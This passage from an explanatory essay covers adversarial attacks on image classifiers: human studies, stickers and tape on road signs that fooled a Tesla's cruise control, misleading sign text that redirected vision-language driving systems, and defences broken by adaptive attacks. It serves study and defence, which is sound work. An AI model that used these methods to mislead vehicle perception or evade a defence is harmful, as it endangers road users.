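| The network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Nine other digits, for an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Two labels, for an altered 3D object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels and 48 pictures, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. A person answering at random has a 37.2% chance of one match and about a 26.4% chance of more, so by this measure

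26.4% + ½ × 37.2% = 45%

of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the pictures. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post that uses the same data, makes a related correction to the first experiment. When it counts only people whose scores were too high to be easily explained by luck, the share falls from 98% to 81.2%.

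Dujmović and colleagues also suspected that people were eliminating implausible labels. For example, a network had labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". That label is easy to choose if the others have nothing to do with orange curves, but harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers tested this on 200 people, using ten pictures with four labels each. People agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random and 28.5% when they were plausible alternatives, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

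The researchers chose the rival labels because they fitted the pictures, so some drop was inevitable. But the network had all those labels available too, and was still more than 99% confident in its own label. When the researchers used a standard method to make new fooling images that resembled television static, people did no better than chance. With rival labels, people also did slightly worse than chance on pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, so a pattern can affect many networks without meaning anything to people.

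Predicting a network's mistake is also different from making it, as the blog post points out. In the experiment with digits, Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had misread each digit and asked what the machine had mistaken it for. Someone who answers "7" for an altered 4 may know that it is a 4. This objection applies less to the experiment in which people chose from 48 labels to say what a fooling image was, but average agreement with the network there was only 10%.

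Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can make that distinction, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list. This is a reasonable defence of the label, but it does little to justify the confidence, since nothing forces a network to be 99% sure. In one famous example, a network labels a panda a gibbon after a change to the picture too faint to notice, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see the gibbon. We can therefore learn little from their results about the faint alterations that first made adversarial examples notorious.

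### Attacks made with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to find small image alterations that strongly disrupted people's recognition of an object or steered it towards a chosen category. Researchers had presumed that people were insensitive to changes of this size. The effect was far larger than the shifts of a few points in the earlier experiments.

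This is probably because a robust network has learned to ignore most faint patterns. To change its answer, an attacker has to alter something more substantial, such as an outline or a patch of fur, which people also use to recognise objects. This fits the earlier finding that a search through one robust network's "deer" images produced a recognisable deer.

If an attack makes careful people see a dog in a photograph of a cat, it is no longer obvious that a network is wrong to label it "dog". Elsayed and colleagues assumed that their alterations left the true class unchanged, and relied on the judgement of viewers with unlimited time to confirm this. They acknowledged that an attack on such viewers would require another way to establish the right answer. The right answer could be the animal that was photographed, which would make both the network and the people wrong, or what the altered picture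 now shows, which would make both right. It would be unfair to fault only the network, since the people gave the same answer.

How people respond to adversarial images affects how researchers score defences. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained increasingly large networks to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested people on attacked images. According to the summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. For those images, the original label is a poor standard for judging the network.

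Suppose 5 of every 100 attacked images no longer show their original class. A network with a robust accuracy of 70% is marked wrong on 30 of the 100, but as few as 25 of those may be real errors. A network that scored 100% would be giving the original label to the 5 images that no longer show that class.

### Where people and robust networks draw the line

Attacks on robust networks also work on people, which suggests that the two might categorize pictures similarly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make networks disagree. They took all six pairs of four robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers in a pair would confidently assign to different categories, such as lion and golden retriever. The search covered eight categories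 and produced 1,008 pictures.

Sixty people then chose between the two categories for 168 pictures each, with no time limit, and said how sure they were. Each picture had ten judges, and the researchers compared each judge's choice with the classifier's answer and with the majority view of the other nine.

| Classifier | Matched people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
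| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The four classifiers were bound to match people's choices about 50% of the time on average, because each picture compared two classifiers and a person's choice always matched exactly one of them. But a classifier that sorted pictures as people do could have matched most of their choices, while the others matched fewer than half. The researchers simulated this by generating artificial human choices from one classifier's predictions, and that classifier then scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, none of the four stood out. They did no better on pictures about which all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

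The search deliberately exploited each classifier's peculiarities, so these scores exaggerate how much classifiers and people disagree in general. On pictures aimed at the other classifiers, the same four matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not match people noticeably more often.

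So robust classifiers and people share some category boundaries but differ about many others. Any two of the 17 classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, and people disagreed with each other on nearly a fifth of comparisons, so neither group has a single way of sorting these pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) proposes that people are especially likely to disagree about pictures that lie on a network's border between two categories.

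The finding by Reznik and colleagues is consistent with the one by Gaziv and colleagues, because adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer steady on images close to ordinary photographs. Many of the generated pictures were hybrids far from any photograph, which the training did not cover. Few real systems will encounter such pictures unless somebody makes them on purpose.

### Limits of the human benchmark

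Nearly all these experiments favour people in one respect, because the researchers designed the images to fool networks and then showed them to people. The four classifiers in the last experiment did much worse on pictures designed to fool them than on the rest. Nobody has been able to design pictures to fool a particular person. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each of us may have individual weaknesses that such pictures would reveal.

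It is fairer to compare people with networks that the attack did not target either. Faint alterations still usually swayed an untargeted network but barely swayed people. But that network may have had much in common with the ones used to make the attack, because image classifiers often share designs and training data.

Time limits have the opposite bias. Elsayed and colleagues showed people images for 63 milliseconds, partly because so short a glimpse leaves the brain little time to send signals from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which ordinary classifiers cannot do at all. This is a good way to study how vision works, but it is far too generous to the machine as a standard of care, because a careful person who isn't sure what a picture shows will look again. Researchers often limit time even when they are testing ordinary distortions. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a set of heavily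 distorted images and gave its 19 participants 2.5 seconds to look and another two to answer.

People can be hard to fool when they have no time limit. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to identify objects behind visible geometric patterns. On average, they got more than 93% right however strong the pattern was, while several networks did much worse even when it was faint. The sample is tiny, but the gap is consistent with the larger experiments. For most of the attacks that researchers have tried, a person would not have made the same mistake. The main exceptions are attacks made with robust networks.

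The excuse that a human would have made the same error may set too low a standard, even where it is true. The Hand formula does not include human error rates. If a filter for banned images and a human moderator would both miss the same altered picture, the developer may still be negligent for omitting a cheap check that would have caught it. Human performance matters more to causation, since an injured person may struggle to show that the machine left them worse off than a moderator would have.

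For some tasks, the correct answer doesn't depend on human opinion. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. No one would want a computer to copy the answers people give to that question in a hurry, and the same is true of diagnosis.

A correct answer can even count against a network when it is compared with people. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures so heavily that many looked like coloured noise, while making sure that the network kept its original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the accuracy of a second network, which the attack had not targeted, fell to 48.5%. In a pilot, five people also did worse than the targeted network. This does not show that the network sees better than people, because Borji chose the alterations to preserve its correct answers.

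People are more useful for checking whether a test image is fair. In Zhou and Firestone's first experiment, participants preferred a random label to the network's label for only 3 of the 48 pictures. The researchers could not tell beforehand which pictures these would be, so they recommend routinely showing candidate images to people when testing a classifier. A developer who did this with attacked photographs could remove those that no longer match their labels, and would then have much less reason to excuse the remaining errors.

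## Altered road signs and driver-assistance systems

An attacker who alters a digital photograph controls every pixel the network receives. Someone who alters a road sign has much less control, because a car's camera captures the sign as the distance, angle and light change. The alteration has to be large enough for the camera to pick up, so people can usually see it too, even if they don't find it suspicious.

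### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They made the stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore. The network was trained to recognize 17 common types of American road sign and classified 91% of its ordinary test images correctly.

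The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and the network gave the false answer every time. When they filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph, the network gave the false answer in 84.8% of sampled frames, though it had recognised the unaltered sign in every sampled frame. A different set of stickers, spelling "LOVE" and "HATE", worked from only 10 of the 15 positions.

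The car in this earlier work only carried the phone, though CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* and MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) both describe the work as having fooled a self-driving car. The researchers had full access to the network and cropped every picture by hand around the sign. With looser, partly random cropping, the network classified about 70% of the pictures as a 45 mph limit, although it still misclassified about 90% overall.

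A car's software must also find the sign in a whole street scene, using a program called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that such stickers would work on detectors. Eykholt's group later reported that an improved version fooled a detector.

### A strip of tape on a 35 mph sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. The best-known attack came from the security company McAfee in February 2020. Its researchers used two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance technology. They started with four stickers on a speed-limit sign and reduced the change to a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle of the 3 in "35". The car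 displayed a limit of 85 mph.

Drivers of these cars could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the displayed limit. When the driver in the test did so, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph. According to *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020), the test ended at 50 mph because the driver braked.

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could make a person read 85 too, and that it had designed the system to support human drivers, not to drive the car. Neither company reported testing the first claim by asking drivers to read the sign. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it, but they could have missed the alteration whether they read 35 or 85. The shape of the digit is better evidence, because an 8 is closed on the left, while a 3 with a longer middle stroke is still open above and below it. Someone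 close to the sign would almost certainly read 35, though a driver glancing at it from far away might not.

Drivers also know what kind of road they are on. Suppose that on streets like the one in the test, 35 mph signs are 1,000 times as common as 85 mph signs, and that the taped digit looks 20 times as much like an 8 as a 3. The odds that the limit is 85 are then

20 × (1/1,000) = 1 to 50

Even a driver who misread the digit would have good reason to doubt the limit. If the camera's software used only the digit, its mistake is understandable, but its reading was a poor basis for setting a car's speed.

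The other half of Mobileye's reply is stronger, because the driver had to request the new speed, could see "85" on the display and could brake. As Stumpf points out, the cruise control also kept responding to any vehicle in front, so the tape could not make the Tesla drive into stopped traffic. But the tape could still make the car speed up on an empty street with a sharp bend ahead. Mobileye's defence also covers only a camera that informs the driver, whereas Tesla had connected the camera's reading to the cruise control.

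### Published attacks on commercial cars

A successful attack on one car is weak evidence that other cars are vulnerable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested published attacks on four production car models. Two of the 30 combinations of attack and target succeeded, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

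Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over many frames, in which case fooling 84.8% of them would be plenty. A car with a memory needs to recognise the sign only once. Suppose it examines 20 frames as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign in 85% of them, independently of one another. The chance of hiding it throughout is

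0.85²⁰ ≈ 4%

Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs. If a pattern passes for a sign in only 10% of frames, the chance that the car detects it at least once is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Stickers that work in one frame will probably work in the next, so real frames are not independent and the true contrast is smaller. A car may also require several detections before it registers a sign. The calculation still shows why a design that protects against hidden signs can make fake ones more dangerous.

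Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth car had none and also resisted the attacks. The researchers drove at only 5 mph, which gives a camera far more chances to detect a sign than at normal speed, so the tests may overstate how well memory protects against hiding attacks.

Many published attacks probably also exploit quirks of the network they were made for. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an older attack that makes a detector falsely detect a stop sign. It succeeded in 98.6% of simulated scenes against the detector it was designed for, but its success rate against seven other detectors was between 0.5% and 20.4%.

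### Fake signs and misleading text

Ma's group made its own patterns, which look like logos or street art to people but which detectors identify as road signs. In simulated scenes, these fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. The group then drove cars from two leading brands past the patterns, ten times for each set-up. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false warning of children crossing. When the group showed images to 121 people, 21% thought the pattern was a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

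These road tests recorded only what appeared on the car's display. The simulated car made an emergency stop in all ten runs, but the group did not show that a production car would brake.

People and detectors seem to rely on different parts of a stop sign. When researchers in one study left out the text, only 19% of people's answers identified the pattern as a stop sign, but it fooled a detector in 82% of scenes. When they left out the shape, it fooled the detector in only 62%. *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023) similarly found that a common detector took a green sign for a stop sign.

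Inferring a stop sign from shape and colour is sound by the evidence test, because nearly every red octagon on ordinary roads is a stop sign. Drivers use the same cues when a sign is too far away to read. But drivers also know that a red octagon on a pedestrian's T-shirt is not an instruction to stop, and a detector's training data may contain few examples from which it could learn this.

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which read text and can give it too much weight. In *CHAI* (2025), one such system decided to brake at a junction, but when the researchers added a sign with misleading text, it chose to turn left even though pedestrians were crossing. Signs in Spanish and Chinese also worked. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model treated an advertisement as a reason to turn right, and in another test the researchers got it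 to drive past a "Road Closed" sign. These systems are research software, so the results are a warning to developers but not evidence about cars on sale.

### Ordinary damage to signs

A developer can foresee altered signs without imagining an attacker. Eykholt's group disguised its alterations as graffiti because graffiti is so common. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which describes software for inspecting signs, treats graffiti, fading, dents and overgrown foliage as standard types of damage. Menon (2026), in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, warns drivers that recognition can fail if something covers the sign or the sensor. Dirt on the lens can halve detection performance, according to *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019).

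Random damage to a sign is usually less misleading than deliberately designed damage. McAfee's laboratory classifier still read signs correctly when the researchers covered part of them or put stickers in random places.

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator on damaged signs, then searched for realistic cracks, rust and peeling paint that would mislead a network. Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the attack almost always succeeded against some small networks, and that 32 people rated the images nearly as natural as photographs of real damage. Because the researchers selected the damage for its effect, the experiment doesn't show how often weather alone would fool a network. Training on these images also helped networks recognise signs with real damage, so a developer would benefit from it even if nobody attacked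 a sign.

### Precautions outside the classifier

Developers cannot yet rely on the classifier alone, so a careful developer also has to limit what a car does after misreading a sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) compared ten methods of protecting sign classifiers against shadows, natural light and printed patches. Only the paper's own method helped in every combination tested, and its largest gain was 13.2 percentage points.

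A map showing the 35 mph limit would have exposed the false reading of 85. Mobileye mentioned crowdsourced maps in its reply to McAfee as a safeguard for future autonomous cars. Yet the NDSS study found no evidence that 12 of 13 car brands combined their cameras' readings with map data. Maps can be out of date, and roadworks often bring temporary limits that no map shows. One solution is to use whichever limit is lower. Tape could then never make the car exceed the mapped limit, and the car would still slow down for roadworks, but a fake 5 km/h sign would also slow it down.

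The danger from a fake low limit depends largely on how hard the car brakes. Mobileye warns that a misidentified limit could make a system that controls the car's speed apply the brakes. Under European rules for speed assistance, as Mobileye (2023) describes them, the car either slows gently towards the limit or only alerts the driver. Gentle slowing gives the driver time to override the system and traffic behind time to react. It is less suitable for stop signs, because a car that responds too slowly to a real one may enter a junction in front of another vehicle.

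Other sensors can't correct a misread number, since radar can't read a painted sign, but they can keep the misreading from causing a collision. Mobileye argues that real redundancy requires independent sources of information. It builds one complete system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Adding more cameras gives less protection because the same pattern may fool all of them. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

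### Responsibility for someone else's tape

Whoever puts tape on a speed limit sign is at fault, but the car's makers may share the blame if they could have foreseen the tampering. Researchers had been publishing attacks on road signs since 2017. McAfee also told Tesla and Mobileye about its results in the autumn of 2019, months before publishing them. Neither company announced a plan to fix the cars already on the road.

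Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. Up to 5.7 million vehicles of various brands may have had the same Mobileye chip, but nobody appeared to have tested the other brands. McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape did not fool it in those limited tests.

Tesla could reasonably leave the old cars' sign recognition as it was because it could not upgrade them to its newer hardware, but that hardly excuses letting one sign raise the cruising speed by 50 mph. Tesla had introduced the double-tap function in a software release, so it could presumably have used another to cap the increase or make the driver confirm it. Such a change would cost so little that omitting it could be negligent under the Hand formula even if misreadings were rare. An injured person would still have to prove that the change would have prevented the crash, and a driver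 who saw "85" on the display and failed to brake might share the blame.

None of these studies or news reports describes a crash traced to a deliberately altered sign. McAfee called its work "highly academic", and Steve Povolny, one of its researchers, told Fortune (2020) that such an attack was improbable outside a test. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because an investigator could easily overlook two inches of tape. But a vandal who wanted to cause a crash could more easily remove a stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. Deliberate attacks alone may therefore justify only cheap precautions. Dirt, fading and foliage also cause misreadings, and maps and gentle braking reduce the harm from these as well as from attacks, which makes the case for both precautions much stronger.

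## Defences that failed after their authors' tests

Misread signs would be less dangerous if classifiers could withstand deliberate changes to their inputs. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against small perturbations, but stronger attacks later broke almost all of them. The researchers had usually tested their own defences and reported high robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, so a high score can result from a weak attack as well as from a better model.

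### Hiding the gradient without removing the error

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. If a defence makes the gradient zero or random, these attacks can't use it to find images that fool the model, even if such images still exist.

A classifier with a single input shows how this happens. Suppose it calculates

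score = x − 0.5

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture of a cat has x = 0.53, and the perturbation budget is 0.05, so an attacker can choose any value from 0.48 to 0.58. The slope shows that lowering x lowers the score. At x = 0.48 the score is −0.02, and the classifier answers "dog".

A developer adds a defence that rounds x to the middle of its tenth before calculating the score, so values between 0.5 and 0.6 become 0.55 and values between 0.4 and 0.5 become 0.45. The cat's score is 0.05 and stays there if x moves slightly. The slope is zero, so the attack doesn't change x, and the developer records a success for the defence. But at x = 0.48 the rounded value is 0.45, the score is −0.05 and the answer is still "dog". The rounding hasn't changed the classifier's answer on either side of 0.5, so it can't have removed any errors.

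Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways defences hide gradients. Some defences contain steps like the rounding above. Others make random changes to the image or the network, so the slopes differ each time the attack calculates them. Still others pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the slopes become too small or too large to use. Designers sometimes hide gradients on purpose, but often they don't realise they have done it.

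Hidden gradients leave signs that researchers can check for. An attacker who can see a network's parameters can also use any attack that doesn't require them, so having that access should never make the attacker less successful. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step. Allowing larger changes to the image should make an attack more successful, and with no limit it should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the whole image. If any of these expectations fails, hidden gradients are probably blocking the attack.

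### Three rounds of re-testing

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods of detecting altered images, taken from seven recent papers. Detection had seemed easier than classifying such images correctly. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten methods, and several failed even when the attacker didn't know that a detector was present. The methods relied on differences between altered and ordinary images that their designers believed were inherent, but those differences disappeared when an attacker set out to avoid them.

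A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, is a real-life version of the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Goodfellow, one of its designers, had earlier blamed adversarial examples on networks' nearly linear behaviour, which the steps were meant to break up. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Adversarial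 training alone scored 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

Many researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one, although most of their authors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

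The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020, all for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Authors' robust accuracy | Later robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which tries to clean the image first | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity, which combines several dissimilar networks | 48% | 0% |

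The ensemble of dissimilar networks didn't appear to hide its gradient; the original attacks on it had stopped too soon. They used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so an attack that started from the original image could reach the edge of the budget only by moving in the same direction at every step. Longer runs with larger steps cut the accuracy from 48% to 10%, and repeated attempts and another type of attack reduced it to zero.

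Another of the thirteen papers reported almost 40% accuracy with a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square. A classifier has to give all those squares the same answer, so with ten equally common classes it can't be right more than 10% of the time. The authors and reviewers should have realised from the reported figure that the attack had failed.

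Some defences failed only partly. One fell from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of ordinary adversarial training, and Tramèr and colleagues thought that another had made its network somewhat more robust. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for all published defences.

Still, after three rounds like this, a failed attack is weak evidence that a new defence works. Suppose one new defence in ten really works, and that a typical author's test fails to break 80% of those that don't. After such a test finds nothing, the odds that the defence works are

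(1/9) × (1/0.8) = 0.14 to 1

which is a probability of about 12%, hardly more than before. If the test missed only 5% of the bad defences, the probability would be 69%.

### Guidelines and a standard test

In 2019 Carlini and Athalye, who had broken thermometer encoding, joined Goodfellow, one of its designers, and several others in publishing guidelines for evaluating defences. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) recommends a similar protocol, in which authors treat their own results sceptically and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

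Guidelines depend on each author's skill and effort, so two papers that follow them may use attacks of very different strength. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) addresses this by running the same four attacks on every model, with no settings for the author to choose. Croce and others also started a public leaderboard. Their paper *RobustBench* cites a large study in which almost every defence had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than its authors had reported. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

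*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the leaderboard's results as of July 2026. These are the scores of the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images and perturbation budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
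| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10 with the per-value budget, 75.3% accuracy under attack is a large improvement on the 47% that adversarial training scored in 2018. But AutoAttack still causes about 18 errors per 100 images, on top of the six that the model makes without an attacker. The model also shows the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which the best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% right.

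Much of the progress came from training on more images, including artificial ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* that without this extra data, the best robust accuracy had risen by only about 1% a year since 2018. Bunzel also found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024. One method from that year leads all four categories, but an attack designed for it might lower its scores.

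### A defence that gave the attack the wrong target

A fixed test works well for the kinds of defence its designers had in mind. Wang and colleagues proposed a different kind, which adds a "dummy" class for every real one. A CIFAR-10 network then has twenty outputs instead of ten, including both "cat" and "dummy cat". They train the network to label ordinary cats "cat" and adversarially altered cats "dummy cat", then use a separate step to convert every "dummy cat" back to "cat".

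An attack normally counts as successful when some other class scores higher than the true one. Suppose an altered picture of a cat gets these scores:

cat 2, dummy cat 3, dog 1

The attack has pushed "cat" out of first place, but the final answer is still "cat". To cause a real error, it would have to raise "dog" above both "cat" and "dummy cat". An attack designed only to beat "cat" tends to move the picture towards "dummy cat", because training has made that the easiest alternative. The gradient may be perfectly usable, but the attack follows it towards a class that leaves the final answer unchanged.

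In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the defence with an attack that aimed at the right target. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.6% under AutoAttack and 29.5% under the new attack. The new attack took 1,000 steps to AutoAttack's 4,900, and a 100-step version still reduced accuracy to 32.0%, so giving AutoAttack more computation would not have corrected for its wrong target.

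Wang and colleagues had reported 46.7% for the same network with plain adversarial training, so the new defence was apparently less robust than the method it was meant to improve. It classified more unaltered images correctly, 88.8% compared with 82.9%. It seems to have gained accuracy on unaltered images at the expense of robustness, although its authors had presented it as a way to improve both.

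### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired partly by human vision. It gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, collects predictions from many of the network's layers and combines them in a way that limits the influence of any one layer. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Attacks on it also changed pictures in ways that people could recognise, as attacks on genuinely robust networks had done, and this seemed to be independent evidence that the defence worked.

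In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its authors' code and got results similar to the original ones under AutoAttack, with accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. An attack adapted to the defence then reduced accuracy to 11% and 14%. The defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions had hidden the gradient. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognisable changes to the image, but so do attacks on some networks that are not robust.

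An existing check would have exposed the weak test. A researcher replaces the last layer of the defended network with one built so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. Any failure to find one must be due to a flaw in the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran this check with the original evaluation code, which passed only 60% of the time.

The evaluators first reported a robust accuracy close to zero, but had to correct it because of an error in their program. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the program attacked each picture in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget from the previous round's result instead of the original picture. Changes that should have stopped at 8/255 could therefore reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Tramèr,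 the senior evaluator, apologised publicly, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected version.

Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which suggests it offers some protection, though much less than 48%. Fort also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked pictures with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. It may be unfair to count such answers as the network's errors, as with the attacks on robust networks that also fool people. But two pictures can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own successful changes were recognisable.

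The problem isn't confined to images. In 2025 researchers found the same fault in twelve defences for language models.

### Defences that held up

Adversarial training survived the 2018 tests. Athalye and colleagues fooled the network on some images, as its designers had said an attacker could, but found nothing that contradicted the published claims. The designers had checked for every sign of hidden gradients. Their method also has an advantage over most of the failed defences because it makes the network itself change its answers less, instead of obstructing the attack.

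The success of adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding made that attack weak, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks. The dummy-class defence was also a form of adversarial training, and its failure shows that additions to the method can fail. Adversarial training also gives limited protection against kinds of change that the training didn't include.

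Certified defences prove a limit on what any attack can do, instead of searching for attacks. In the one-input example, the original score never changes faster than x does, so a change of 0.05 in x can't lower the score by more than 0.05. A picture at x = 0.60 has a score of 0.10, so no attack within that budget can change the answer. The picture at x = 0.53 has a score of only 0.03, so the developer can't give the same guarantee.

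Rounding would not help the developer here, because the rounded score jumps by 0.1 at each rounding boundary. This means there is no limit on how fast the score changes, so the proof no longer works. A defence that hides the gradient can therefore make an attack fail without providing any basis for a certificate.

Exact calculation is usually impractical for a real network, so researchers prove a cautious limit instead. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, often about 1,000, and combines the network's predictions. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the image can't reverse the result. This guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty, because the program checks only a sample of the possible noise. Each answer also takes a lot of computation because it requires so many predictions.

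The share of images with a certified correct answer is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound. If 40% of images are certified correct and the best attack leaves 60% correct, true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. In every failure described above, a later attack lowered the upper bound.

A robustness certificate covers only the changes it specifies. A certificate for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not guarantee that a model will recognise a road sign with tape on it, and a certified pneumonia detector could still base its diagnosis on the hospital's metal token.

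### When a weak test is negligent

The researchers who proposed these defences tested them with an attack that failed, and concluded that no attack would succeed. That inference is reasonable only if the attack would probably have found any error that existed. Whether they should have known their attack was too weak depends largely on when they were working.

The weak testing in the ICLR papers is partly excusable, because Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques to break the defences. But much of the advice about testing was already in print, and some of the warnings were in the papers' own results. The paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access and 67% against attacks copied from another network, although the attacker with full access should have done at least as much damage. A paper proposing a defence based on random resizing rejected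 a stronger test as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

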